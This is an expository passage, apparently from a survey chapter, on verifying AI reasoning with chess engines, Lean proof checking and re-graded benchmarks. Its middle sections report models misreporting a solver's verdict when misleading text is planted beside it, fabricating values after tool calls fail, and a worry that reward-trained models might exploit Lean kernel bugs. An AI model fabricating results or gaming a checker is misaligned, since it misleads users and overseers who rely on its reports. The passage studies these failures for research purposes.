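An engine can check many of the facts in prose, though it can't replay the prose itself. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, split chess commentary into small claims and had GPT-5.4 check each one with more than 15 chess tools, including Stockfish.

One commentary said that moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. The tools showed that only the first claim was true. The queen had moved to a central square, but it did not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

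The researchers asked models to explain 325 moves to a club player, with and without access to chess tools. These are the shares of checkable claims that failed:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | Not run |

Without tools, the smaller models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. The leading models mostly avoided these mistakes but lost track of the position in longer variations. With tools, the remaining errors were mainly about whether a tactic works.

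More accurate facts did not always lead to better explanations. With or without tools, GPT-5.4's commentary covered about 44 percent of the ideas human experts had identified. Tools helped it notice bad moves, which it had almost never criticised without them, but it could do so by simply repeating the engine's assessment.

The checker can make mistakes because a language model decides which tool to call and how to read the result. Hebbar and colleagues asked four experienced players to judge 50 of the claims. The players agreed with 83 to 94 percent of the checker's rejections, but with only 14 to 57 percent of its 15 acceptances. Sometimes the tools returned the right evidence and the checker misread it. Tools still greatly reduced its errors. Among 29 claims that all four players confidently called false, the checker failed to reject 21 percent with tools and 48 percent without them.

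The models in this test explained moves they had not chosen, so we can check whether their commentary is accurate about the board, but not whether it is faithful to how they chose a move.

### Models that play and explain

Much of the training data for models that choose their own moves also comes from explaining moves after the fact. Tang and colleagues gave a language model Stockfish's best line for each puzzle and told it to write as if it were discovering the solution, without revealing that it had seen the answer. They trained a smaller model, C1, on the resulting text, then rewarded it when its final move matched Stockfish's.

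C1 solved 48.1 percent of the puzzles, while its teacher solved 40.8 percent without help. For the training examples, Stockfish found the move by searching, and the teacher wrote reasons for it afterwards. Even if every sentence in those examples is valid, they don't describe how the move was found. C1 could learn to use such reasons to choose a move, or learn to choose the move and produce the reasons separately, and the reward was the same either way.

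*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, which connects a small language model to Leela's network so that the language model can use Leela's activations while it writes. In each of seven rounds of training, QUEEN explained the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. The researchers then used Stockfish to remove examples with bad moves and trained QUEEN on the rest.

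QUEEN's estimated Lichess rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. C1 lost all 32 of its games. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake in 91.6 percent, and its whole predicted line did in 68.8 percent. Checking the line tests more of the explanation than checking the move, because a model can find a good move and follow it with a bad continuation.

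QUEEN explained chess moves less well than it played them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used chess concepts correctly and avoided false statements. It gave QUEEN's 2.76 and its own 3.61. It may have favoured its own explanations, but it also rated Gemini's above QUEEN's, at 3.30. Bhaskar and colleagues think that mistakes about concepts pass from one round of training to the next when the explanations are merged.

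The researchers also tested whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's preferred move and adds an explanation. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, it chose a different move from Leela 53.8 percent of the time. This is evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show that the written reasons determine the move, because a model could also choose among near-equal moves for reasons it never writes down. In the shortened example they print, the best move appears before the explanation. QUEEN also depends heavily on Leela's activations, which Jenner and colleagues showed can already contain later moves, so it may read a line from those activations and put it into words.

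### When a model misreports the solver

Even if the solver is exact, a user often sees only a model's account of the result. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, gave five open models a solver's verified verdict on whether a logical formula can be satisfied. With neutral wording, four models always reported the verdict correctly and the fifth reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text planted next to the verdict made reversals far more common. Huang and Deng recommend that the software display the conclusion directly from the solver's verdict instead of relying on the model to report it.

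Misreporting can also occur without an attacker, when a tool returns nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool call fail. The model misreported the result in 10.2 percent of responses with a neutral prompt, and in 14.1 percent when the prompt told it to base its answer on the tool's output. In these responses, it stated a value the tool had not supplied, passed on a corrupted value as the answer, or gave a false reason for not answering.

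Almost all of this happened when the tool reported success but returned unusable data. When the prompt told the model to rely on the tool, the rate was zero if the tool returned an error message and 45.3 percent if it reported success but had blanked out the value. The values came from fictional company systems, not from solvers, but a solver's output can also be empty or cut off. Comparing the response with a log of what the tool returned would expose the mismatch. Sethi and colleagues also reduced the rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded.

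## Checking written reasoning with proof assistants

A short program can replay an A* trace because every step is one of a few operations. The steps of a mathematical argument are more varied, since each may rely on any definition or earlier result. Proof assistants can handle this variety by having people or AI models write statements and proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check each inference. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer.

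Lean dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular proof assistant language among mathematicians and uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

### From a sentence to a checked proof

Suppose a model writes that a is greater than b and b is greater than c, so a is greater than c, where the letters stand for real numbers. In Lean, this step and its proof could look like this:

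```
theorem step (a b c : ℝ) (h₁ : a > b) (h₂ : b > c) : a > c := by
  apply lt_trans h₂
  exact h₁
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces three real numbers, names the two premises h₁ and h₂, and ends with the conclusion, a > c. The other two lines are the proof, which starts with one goal, a > c. The second line applies a library theorem, which states that if x < y and y < z, then x < z. Lean treats b > c as another way of writing c < b, so h₂ meets the theorem's first condition, and the goal becomes b < a. The third line supplies h₁, which is the same claim written as a > b. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

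Lean turns these instructions into a proof object, and a small program called the kernel checks that the object proves the stated theorem. The check doesn't depend on how the author came up with the instructions, so a model could guess thousands of times and the kernel would still accept only a valid proof.

The kernel is an exact reference unless it has bugs, and in 2026 bugs became a practical concern. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean users have long run important proofs through several independently written checkers, because different programs are unlikely to share a bug. Few bugs turned up for years. Then AI models became very good at finding them, and there was a short spike of discoveries in the kernel and other checkers. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

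### When Lean finds no proof

Now suppose the model had concluded that c is greater than a. No proof of this exists, so every attempt to find one will fail. But attempts also fail on true statements. A language model trained for the purpose usually writes the proofs, and it may be too weak or run out of time. Some statements can also be neither proved nor disproved. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a step is false.

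Proving the negation is much stronger evidence. For the false step, this means finding numbers that satisfy both premises but not the conclusion c > a, such as a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1. The kernel can confirm this counterexample. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to prove both a statement and its negation, and counts the result as inconclusive if neither attempt succeeds. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) saves time by first having a language model rate how suspicious each step looks. It then tries to prove the steps that seem right and disprove the ones that seem wrong.

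Even a disproof applies only to the statement in Lean. If the translation of the model's original step had left out the premise that b is greater than c, the numbers 3, 2 and 5 would refute the translation, even though the step was correct.

A successful proof can also miss an error in the written argument. Wang and colleagues describe an argument that derives a second claim from a first, then a third from the second. A strong prover might get from the first claim to the third by a different route, which would hide a mistake in the middle. They avoid this by splitting a written proof into small transitions, each with its own assumptions and goal, and checking each one separately.

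### Choosing the best of five solutions

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used Lean to choose among a model's solutions to a maths problem. Each model wrote five solutions, which the system split into steps. GPT-4o translated each step into a Lean statement, and the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried up to 16 times to prove it. Each step ended in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved.

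A tiny neural network, trained on solutions whose final answers were known to be right or wrong, turned the sequence of states into a score for the whole solution. Safe combined this score with one from a process reward model, which reads the steps and predicts whether they will lead to the right answer, and chose the solution with the highest combined score.

These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

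| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 49.1 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Most common of five answers | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Lean states alone | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Best process reward model | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Best pair of reward models | 59.6 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| Safe | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
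| Any of the five correct | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

The small network did at least as well as taking the most common answer, even though its only input was which of the four states each step was in, without the text of the solution. But much of Safe's lead over a single reward model seems to come from combining two scorers. A pair of ordinary reward models, without Lean, came within one percentage point of Safe for three of the four models.

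None of Safe's four states records a disproof, so a step that was translated but not proved might be false, mistranslated or too hard for the prover. Liu and colleagues collected 30,809 translated steps and proved 81.2 percent of them overall and 72.3 percent of those in geometry. They don't know how many of the rest were provable. Their results measure how often Safe picked a correct final answer, but not how often it identified a false step.

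Wang and colleagues tested the second ability directly. GPT-4o wrote proofs for 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, and experts marked the first wrong step in each faulty proof. Without help, GPT-5.4 correctly named the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 72.3 percent of cases. FaithSieve, which uses the same model with Lean, did so in 81.4 percent. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 75.0 and 84.5 percent.

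### Errors in translation

The kernel checks the formal statement without access to the original sentence. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. A system that tried to prove the negation would quickly succeed, and a careless reader might conclude that something was wrong with the theorem.

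A translation can also omit or add an assumption, reverse an implication, confuse "for all" with "there exists", or make the conclusion weaker or stronger. Wang and colleagues list all of these. Cornish and colleagues instead classify errors by their effect on the verdict, as either error induction, where a valid step becomes a false statement, or silent correction, where an invalid step becomes a true one. Both teams call a translation "faithful" if the Lean statement means the same as the sentence, whether or not the sentence reflects how the model reached its answer.

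To measure both kinds of error without paying experts to write translations, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had already judged correct. GPT-5.2 then changed each step slightly to make it invalid. Three language models judged that this had worked in 97.8 percent of cases on average. Eight translators turned both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each statement. The researchers combined the results into one number:

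½ × R + ½ × S + F

R is the share of valid steps whose translation was refuted, S is the share of invalid steps whose translation was proved, and F is the share of all steps with no usable translation. Together, they give a minimum estimate of how often a translator goes wrong. A weak prover can only lower this estimate, because inconclusive cases don't count as errors. A useless translator could still get a perfect score by turning every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid step into "0 = 1".

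In one case, a solution used the equation 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version of a step replaced the number 45 with 51. A translator called Kimina correctly translated x as a real number in the original step, but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the altered step's premises were contradictory. Any claim follows from contradictory premises, so Lean could accept a proof of the false claim.

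All four models built specifically for translation often made silent corrections. Goedel, which did best on valid steps, made them most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think these corrections are probably a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean. A translator that repairs small slips helps someone trying to prove a theorem, but it removes the errors that someone checking a model's reasoning is looking for. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made fewer silent corrections than the specialised ones.

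The share of altered steps that became provable in Goedel's translation also depended on the kind of error. It rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets when the researchers used mechanical edits, such as changing a number or swapping an operator. They suggest that a strong model detects crude errors more easily and corrects them. Part of the increase may instead arise because a mechanical edit sometimes leaves the step true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd".

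FaithSieve tries to catch bad translations before they reach the prover. A checker compares the Lean statement with the original claim and gives it a score between 0 and 1:

score = √(P × C) × H

P measures how well the premises match, C how well the conclusion matches, and H how well the overall meaning matches, including the direction of the implication. A translation with only a quarter of its premises would score 0.5 even if everything else were right. If a score is too low, the system rewrites the statement and tries again. If it stays too low, the system doesn't use Lean on that step.

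Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the shares of olympiad proofs judged exactly right:

| Version | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the proof directly | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small steps, no formal checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Full system with a looser translation check | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Full system without small steps | 60.9% | 62.3% |

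With GPT-5.4, loosening the translation check made the system slightly worse than a model working without Lean. For the much smaller Qwen model, most of the improvement came from splitting the proof into small steps, and Lean added about three points. The translation check is a fallible judgment about meaning, so the verdict on an English sentence can be wrong even if Lean's kernel makes no mistakes.

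### Lean's verdict as a training signal

A model that writes its proofs in Lean can learn from whether the kernel accepts them, without any translation. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the prover in Safe, was trained partly this way, through reinforcement learning with feedback from Lean. Liu and colleagues suggest that Safe's checks could also supply rewards for individual steps written in ordinary language. They estimate that checking a step takes four to eight times as many language model calls as scoring it with a process reward model. A lower limit on proof attempts would reduce the number of calls. Lowering the limit from 16 attempts per statement to 8 cut the average from 6.97 to 2.67, and the prover still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

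Noise is a harder problem than cost. The translator and the prover both make too many mistakes for Liu and colleagues to assign a precise reward to each step. If training rewarded every step that Lean could prove, a true step too difficult for the prover would earn nothing, while a false step would earn a reward whenever the translator silently corrected it. A model trained this way could learn to make mistakes that the translator corrects. Cornish and colleagues suggest training translators on invalid steps to teach them to preserve errors.

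Rewarding a model for proofs that Lean accepts also gives it a reason to look for bugs in Lean's kernel. Breitner writes that some people worried about AI agents exploiting a bug instead of writing a proof, but that he had not yet seen one try this without being asked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. It implies a very precise estimate of how many primes there are up to a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. Alpöge released no ordinary paper, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions had run to more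 than 250,000 pages. The proof was too long for anyone to check by reading in a reasonable time.

The Lean and Mathlib communities published the certification the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It answers four questions that Buzzard had posted nine days earlier for anyone assessing an AI-written proof in Lean: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

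The formal statement was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof, and experts had examined it carefully. This avoids most of the translation problem. Safe and FaithSieve need an accurate translation of every step they check, but a proof written in Lean needs only its final statement to match the theorem in words. The intermediate steps can take any form, however strange, as long as they prove that statement.

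The formal statements of other theorems are harder to check. Buzzard discusses an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that the system managed to prove it.

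Someone also has to check that the code proves the claimed theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that the code for about 38 of 290 theorems didn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

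Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which contained no code that could interfere with the checking. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks on computers at the University of Waterloo and confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check matters because an author could otherwise add an unproved assumption and derive the theorem from it. An independent checker called nanoda examined the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends and found no errors. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran the same checker on the full exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

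On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Its theorem statements are identical to the original's. Rubinstein reported the next day that it had passed all his checks, including those by six kernels. He describes it as a rewrite of the first proof, so it isn't an independent discovery.

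Lean gave both versions the same verdict, so the verdict doesn't show which lines contain the important ideas or how Claude arrived at them. In the maze experiments, models reached correct routes through invalid traces. Here every step is valid, but there is still no evidence of faithfulness, because a finished proof need not preserve the dead ends, guesses and analogies that led to it, and an author can replace almost all of the text without changing the verdict.

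Our knowledge of the discovery comes from Alpöge. He had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together on a simpler problem, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation for the full hypothesis. By his account, Claude then went far beyond him. For example, it suggested repeating a construction called a theta lift about √X times when estimating a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge also gave a dated list of the main steps, which Claude had compiled afterwards by searching through their work. He warned that where Claude knew the subject better than he did, he was paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense. Lean can't check any of this history. The original conversations would be better evidence, but they would also be mostly written reasoning, with the same uncertainty about what it leaves out.

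It is easier to find out how the proof works than how Claude found it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, which he calls a work in progress. The 22 November version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and uses Lean to check some of the connections between them separately. One check assumes a bound on sums over primes and confirms that the Riemann hypothesis follows from it. A mathematician can therefore rely on that part of the argument while studying where the bound comes from, which is the main difficulty according to the atlas.

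## When the model is more accurate than the reference

Most references are less reliable than Lean's kernel. People make mistakes when they write answer keys and label images. These mistakes hardly matter while a model is weak, because the model is wrong in nearly every disagreement with the reference. As the model improves, it makes fewer errors but the reference's errors remain, so the model is right in a growing share of the disagreements.

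### Which side is wrong

Suppose the model gets a share *m* of yes-or-no questions wrong and the reference gets a share *r* wrong. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the reference is right or wrong.

They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The model alone is wrong on a share *m*(1 − *r*) of the questions, and the reference alone on a share *r*(1 − *m*). Adding these gives the disagreement rate:

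*m* + *r* − 2*mr*

The reference is therefore at fault in this share of the disagreements:

*r*(1 − *m*) / (*m* + *r* − 2*mr*)

If the reference is wrong 5 percent of the time, the results are:

| Model's true error rate | Disagreement rate | Disagreements where the reference is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.0% | 7% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 32% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |

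If a test treats the reference as correct, it counts every disagreement as the model's error. Suppose the reference is wrong on 5 percent of two-choice questions, and its errors are independent of the model's. Cutting the model's true error rate from 10 to 1 percent then lowers its measured error rate only from 14 to 5.9 percent.

The first row shows why a fallible reference is often good enough for a weak model. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) accepts engine evaluations for this reason. It calls the engine a "sufficiently high-resolution ruler" for language models that often misunderstand the board, but not a source of ground truth.

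If the reference's error rate *r* is known, the model's true error rate is *m* = (*d* − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*), where *d* is the disagreement rate. But for a strong model, this estimate is sensitive to small changes in *r*. With 5.9 percent disagreement, it is 1 percent if *r* is 5 percent, but about 1.5 percent if *r* is 4.5 percent and 0.4 percent if *r* is 5.5 percent. The reference's error rate also varies with the type of question, as it did for chess engines in different endgames, so a model can be more accurate than its reference on some questions and less accurate on others.

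### Errors that both sides make

It is often wrong to assume that the model's errors are independent of the reference's, because some questions are hard for everyone and many models learn from the same kind of labels later used to test them. If both are wrong on a share *s* of the questions, the disagreement rate becomes *m* + *r* − 2*s*, because each shared error is counted in both *m* and *r* but produces no disagreement.

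Suppose again that the reference is wrong 5 percent of the time. Model A is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the reference, so it disagrees with the reference on 5.9 percent of the questions. Model B is wrong 5 percent of the time but shares four-fifths of its errors with the reference, so it disagrees on only 2 percent. B makes five times as many mistakes as A but scores higher when graded against the reference.

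If the model disagrees with the reference less often than the reference is wrong, their errors can't be independent. Otherwise, finding shared errors requires checking questions on which the two agree.

### What re-grading found

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six physics benchmarks. The reviewers first decided whether the question and its reference answer were sound, and then whether the model's answer was right. Of 308 audited cases that had been marked as errors, 194 (63 percent) were due to flaws in the benchmark. In another 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the remaining 19 the model had made a real mistake.

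One benchmark error was a question that asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two conventions to use, even though their answers differ by a factor of four. In a typical grading error, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 63 percent is not the share of all questions that are faulty, or even of all disagreements. This selection favours finding faults in the benchmark, because a wrong answer key causes every correct attempt to be rejected, while a model's occasional slips seldom affect every attempt.

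The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol rose sharply on the three benchmarks that experts had written from scratch:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 and 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 and 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 and 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The scores before and after are not strictly comparable, especially for HLE-Physics, which lost 86 questions. The official answers for CritPt were not available, so the physicists derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 percent against these answers on 56 questions before anyone reworded them, so repairs to the questions explain little of the increase.

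*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) corrects a test in which a model picks the dictionary sense of a word in context. In the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth," the old label for "study" was the activity of investigating. Lexicographers changed it to the sense of a written document because the next sentence calls the study "the report".

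The team ran eight versions of GPT-5.5 on 4,917 items and flagged the 363 where at least six versions gave an answer that differed from the label. Three lexicographers reviewed the flagged items independently. Their majority decisions changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. GPT-5.5's score rose from 91.8 to 95.6 percent because 190 of its answers changed from incorrect to correct and 5 changed from correct to incorrect.

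The figures imply that GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as the old labels, not clearly better. Judged by the corrected labels, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 214 of the remaining 4,861 items, and the old labels were wrong on 211. Only the old label was wrong on 190 items, and only GPT-5.5 was wrong on about as many.

The lexicographers saw only items that GPT-5.5 disputed, so errors it shared with the old labels mostly stayed in the test. Five model families that had no part in the selection unanimously disputed only 16 of the 4,554 unreviewed labels, though this check can't find errors that all of them share with the labels. The corrections don't simply reflect GPT-5.5's preferences, since Claude Fable 5, released after the selection, gained 177 items and lost 17 under the corrected labels.

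The study also contains a real case that resembles models A and B. The old labels had already been corrected in 2022. On the original labels, an older specialised system called SANDWiCH scored 86.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 85.4. On the newly corrected labels, SANDWiCH fell to 85.2 and GPT-5.5 rose to 95.6. Philippov and colleagues think the older systems still share some of the labels' errors.

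Benchmark builders can increase the share of wrong labels by keeping only questions that models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition that people have relabelled twice. The original labels were wrong for 11.1 percent of all the images, but for 61 percent of those that all 66 of Guo's classifiers missed. Only 11 percent of these missed images had a correct label and a single labelled object, which is the kind of image such a filter is meant to find.

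Guo also re-scored models on half of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built with a filter like this. Adding the correct answers while still accepting the old ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. Accepting only the correct answers, on images that had one, raised it only from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. Under this rule, 26 percent of the model's answers previously marked wrong became right, but 13 percent of those previously marked right became wrong because they had matched labels for objects that weren't in the picture.

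### Signs that a model has passed its reference

The most direct test is to have experts review a random sample of the disagreements. If the reference is wrong on a share *r* of yes-or-no questions, the model on a share *m*, and both on a share *s*, then the reference alone is wrong on *r* − *s* and the model alone on *m* − *s*. The difference is *r* − *m*, so the model is more accurate if the reference is at fault in more than half of the disagreements, however many errors they share. With 100 reviewed disagreements, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 60 decisions in the model's favour would be just enough to conclude that it is more accurate.

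Having experts settle disagreements between the model and the reference only works if the experts are more reliable than both, and their time is expensive. Ansari and colleagues could not find enough specialists to review all 70 CritPt questions, and Philippov and colleagues ruled out a full review of their test as too expensive. Philippov's three lexicographers all chose the same sense for only 124 of the 363 flagged items, so some questions may have no single right answer. The lexicographers may also have been influenced by their screen, which highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had considered plausible. In Guo's study, the two human relabellings of ImageNet disagreed for 14 percent of images on whether the original label was right.

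AI judges cost less, but their reliability varies. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for wrong labels and counted an error only when both reported one. On ImageNet images that classifiers had failed on, 86 percent of the errors counted were real, and the judges found 68 percent of the wrong labels. On another benchmark, ImageNet-A, a human annotator found about 14 wrong labels among 140 images, and the judges found one of them.

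A second test is to consult a stronger reference, or to let the same one run for longer. If the new answers move towards the model's, the model was probably right. The test mostly requires computing time, and checking only the disagreements reduces it. Searching ten times as long as Ruoss and colleagues did would take over 240 years of computing for their whole set of chess positions, but about 15 years for 6 percent of it, and the work can run on many machines at once.

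An engine given more time can still repeat its mistakes, so more time might not have helped Stockfish evaluate the fortress correctly. A stronger reference may also agree with the model because one learned from the other, as Stockfish's network did from Leela's. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that either is right.

In games, the model can also play against its reference. The rules decide who wins, so this needs no judge, but it takes many games. A lead of 10 Elo points means scoring about 51.4 percent, and a match without draws would need roughly 4,600 games to distinguish that from an even contest. Ruoss and colleagues played 400 games between each pair of players, and their ratings have margins of 15 to 25 points. Their largest network, rated 2299, and Leela's policy, rated 2292, are therefore too close to separate. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than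 They Look* (2026) lists sampling error, draws and dependence on playing strength as problems for rankings based on engine games.

A match result is also weak evidence about which player is right in a particular position. The stronger player can misjudge a position that the weaker one judges correctly, and a different time limit can change who wins the match.

A model's labels can also rival human ones. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel 226,036 training examples, then retrained three older systems on the new labels without changing anything else. The systems scored several points higher on tests that had not been relabelled. This suggests that GPT-5.5's labels were better for training than the human ones, though they may have helped partly because they were more consistent.

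### Probes trained on wrong labels

Errors in the reference distort a probe's measured accuracy just as they distort a model's. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a probe that recovers the correct answer from the activations every time scores 95 percent, while one that also reproduces the reference's errors scores 100 percent. In AlphaZero, the probe's largest "errors" came from Stockfish's static score, and the probe's predictions in those cases were probably closer to the truth than the labels.

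The damage that wrong labels do to a probe depends on whether they follow a pattern. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained image classifiers after replacing 20 to 100 percent of the training labels at random. They used the same corrupted labels to find, for each class, the directions in which a layer's activations varied most. Their probe assigned a new image to the class whose directions best fitted its activations. In most of the networks, at least one layer gave the probe better accuracy on correctly labelled test images than the network's own output. The wrong labels were scattered over many classes, so their effects could largely cancel out.

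Systematic errors don't cancel out in this way. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares random and systematic errors in a text classifier's training labels. Changing 20 percent of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Changing them to the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Reference systems tend to make systematic errors. For example, an evaluation that ignores recaptures will ignore them in every exchange.

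Some labelling errors have little effect on a study's averages. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. Their stored labels counted some correct answers as wrong, for example when the model wrote "true" and the key said "yes". Fixing these labels changed the reported results only slightly, with the largest change being a drop from 79.7 to 77.9 percent in how often a probe missed one type of failure. But individual examples were less reliable. One classifier used a single failed attempt per problem, and for the larger model 20.3 percent of these attempts were not verified failures.

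To find out whether a probe tracks the truth or the reference's labels, researchers need examples where the two differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes for true and false statements. The probe may also be tracking what the model itself treats as true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo." A map shows that this is false, but not whether the model treats it as false. If the model knows more than the people who wrote the labels, a probe trained on those labels can learn to mark the model's correct beliefs as errors.

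### Right answers that count as errors

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a case in which a model was more accurate than its reference answers. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of them with wrong answers. After about 4,000 training steps, the network gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. From about step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong answers.

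The correct answers remained in the network. At the end of training, the logit lens read the correct first digit of a corrupted sum about 50 percent of the time at the second-to-last layer, and the memorised wrong digit about 10 percent of the time. At the last layer, these figures were close to 0 and 100 percent.

The last layer replaces correct answers with wrong ones. A researcher who trusted the training labels would think the network got almost nothing right until that layer and only then reached the correct answers.

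### Models that copy an engine's labels

A model trained on an engine's output can learn flaws in the labels. Ruoss and colleagues labeled all forced mates the same, so their network was not trained to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. It also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another each turn. It sometimes drew or even lost games that it should have won. Comparing its moves with the labels would not reveal the problem, because every move that keeps a forced mate has the highest possible score. To address this, the researchers used Stockfish to choose the move when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99 percent and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning.

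A trained network can make mistakes that don't come from its reference. Leela's policy learns to match the moves that its search explores most, so a bad search could have taught it the quiet moves it prefers in forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by checking what the search would recommend in those positions. It would have favoured another move in a few puzzles, but in the rest it would have put almost all of its weight on the correct solution, so there the network had failed to match a correct target.

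## Checks that need no stronger reference

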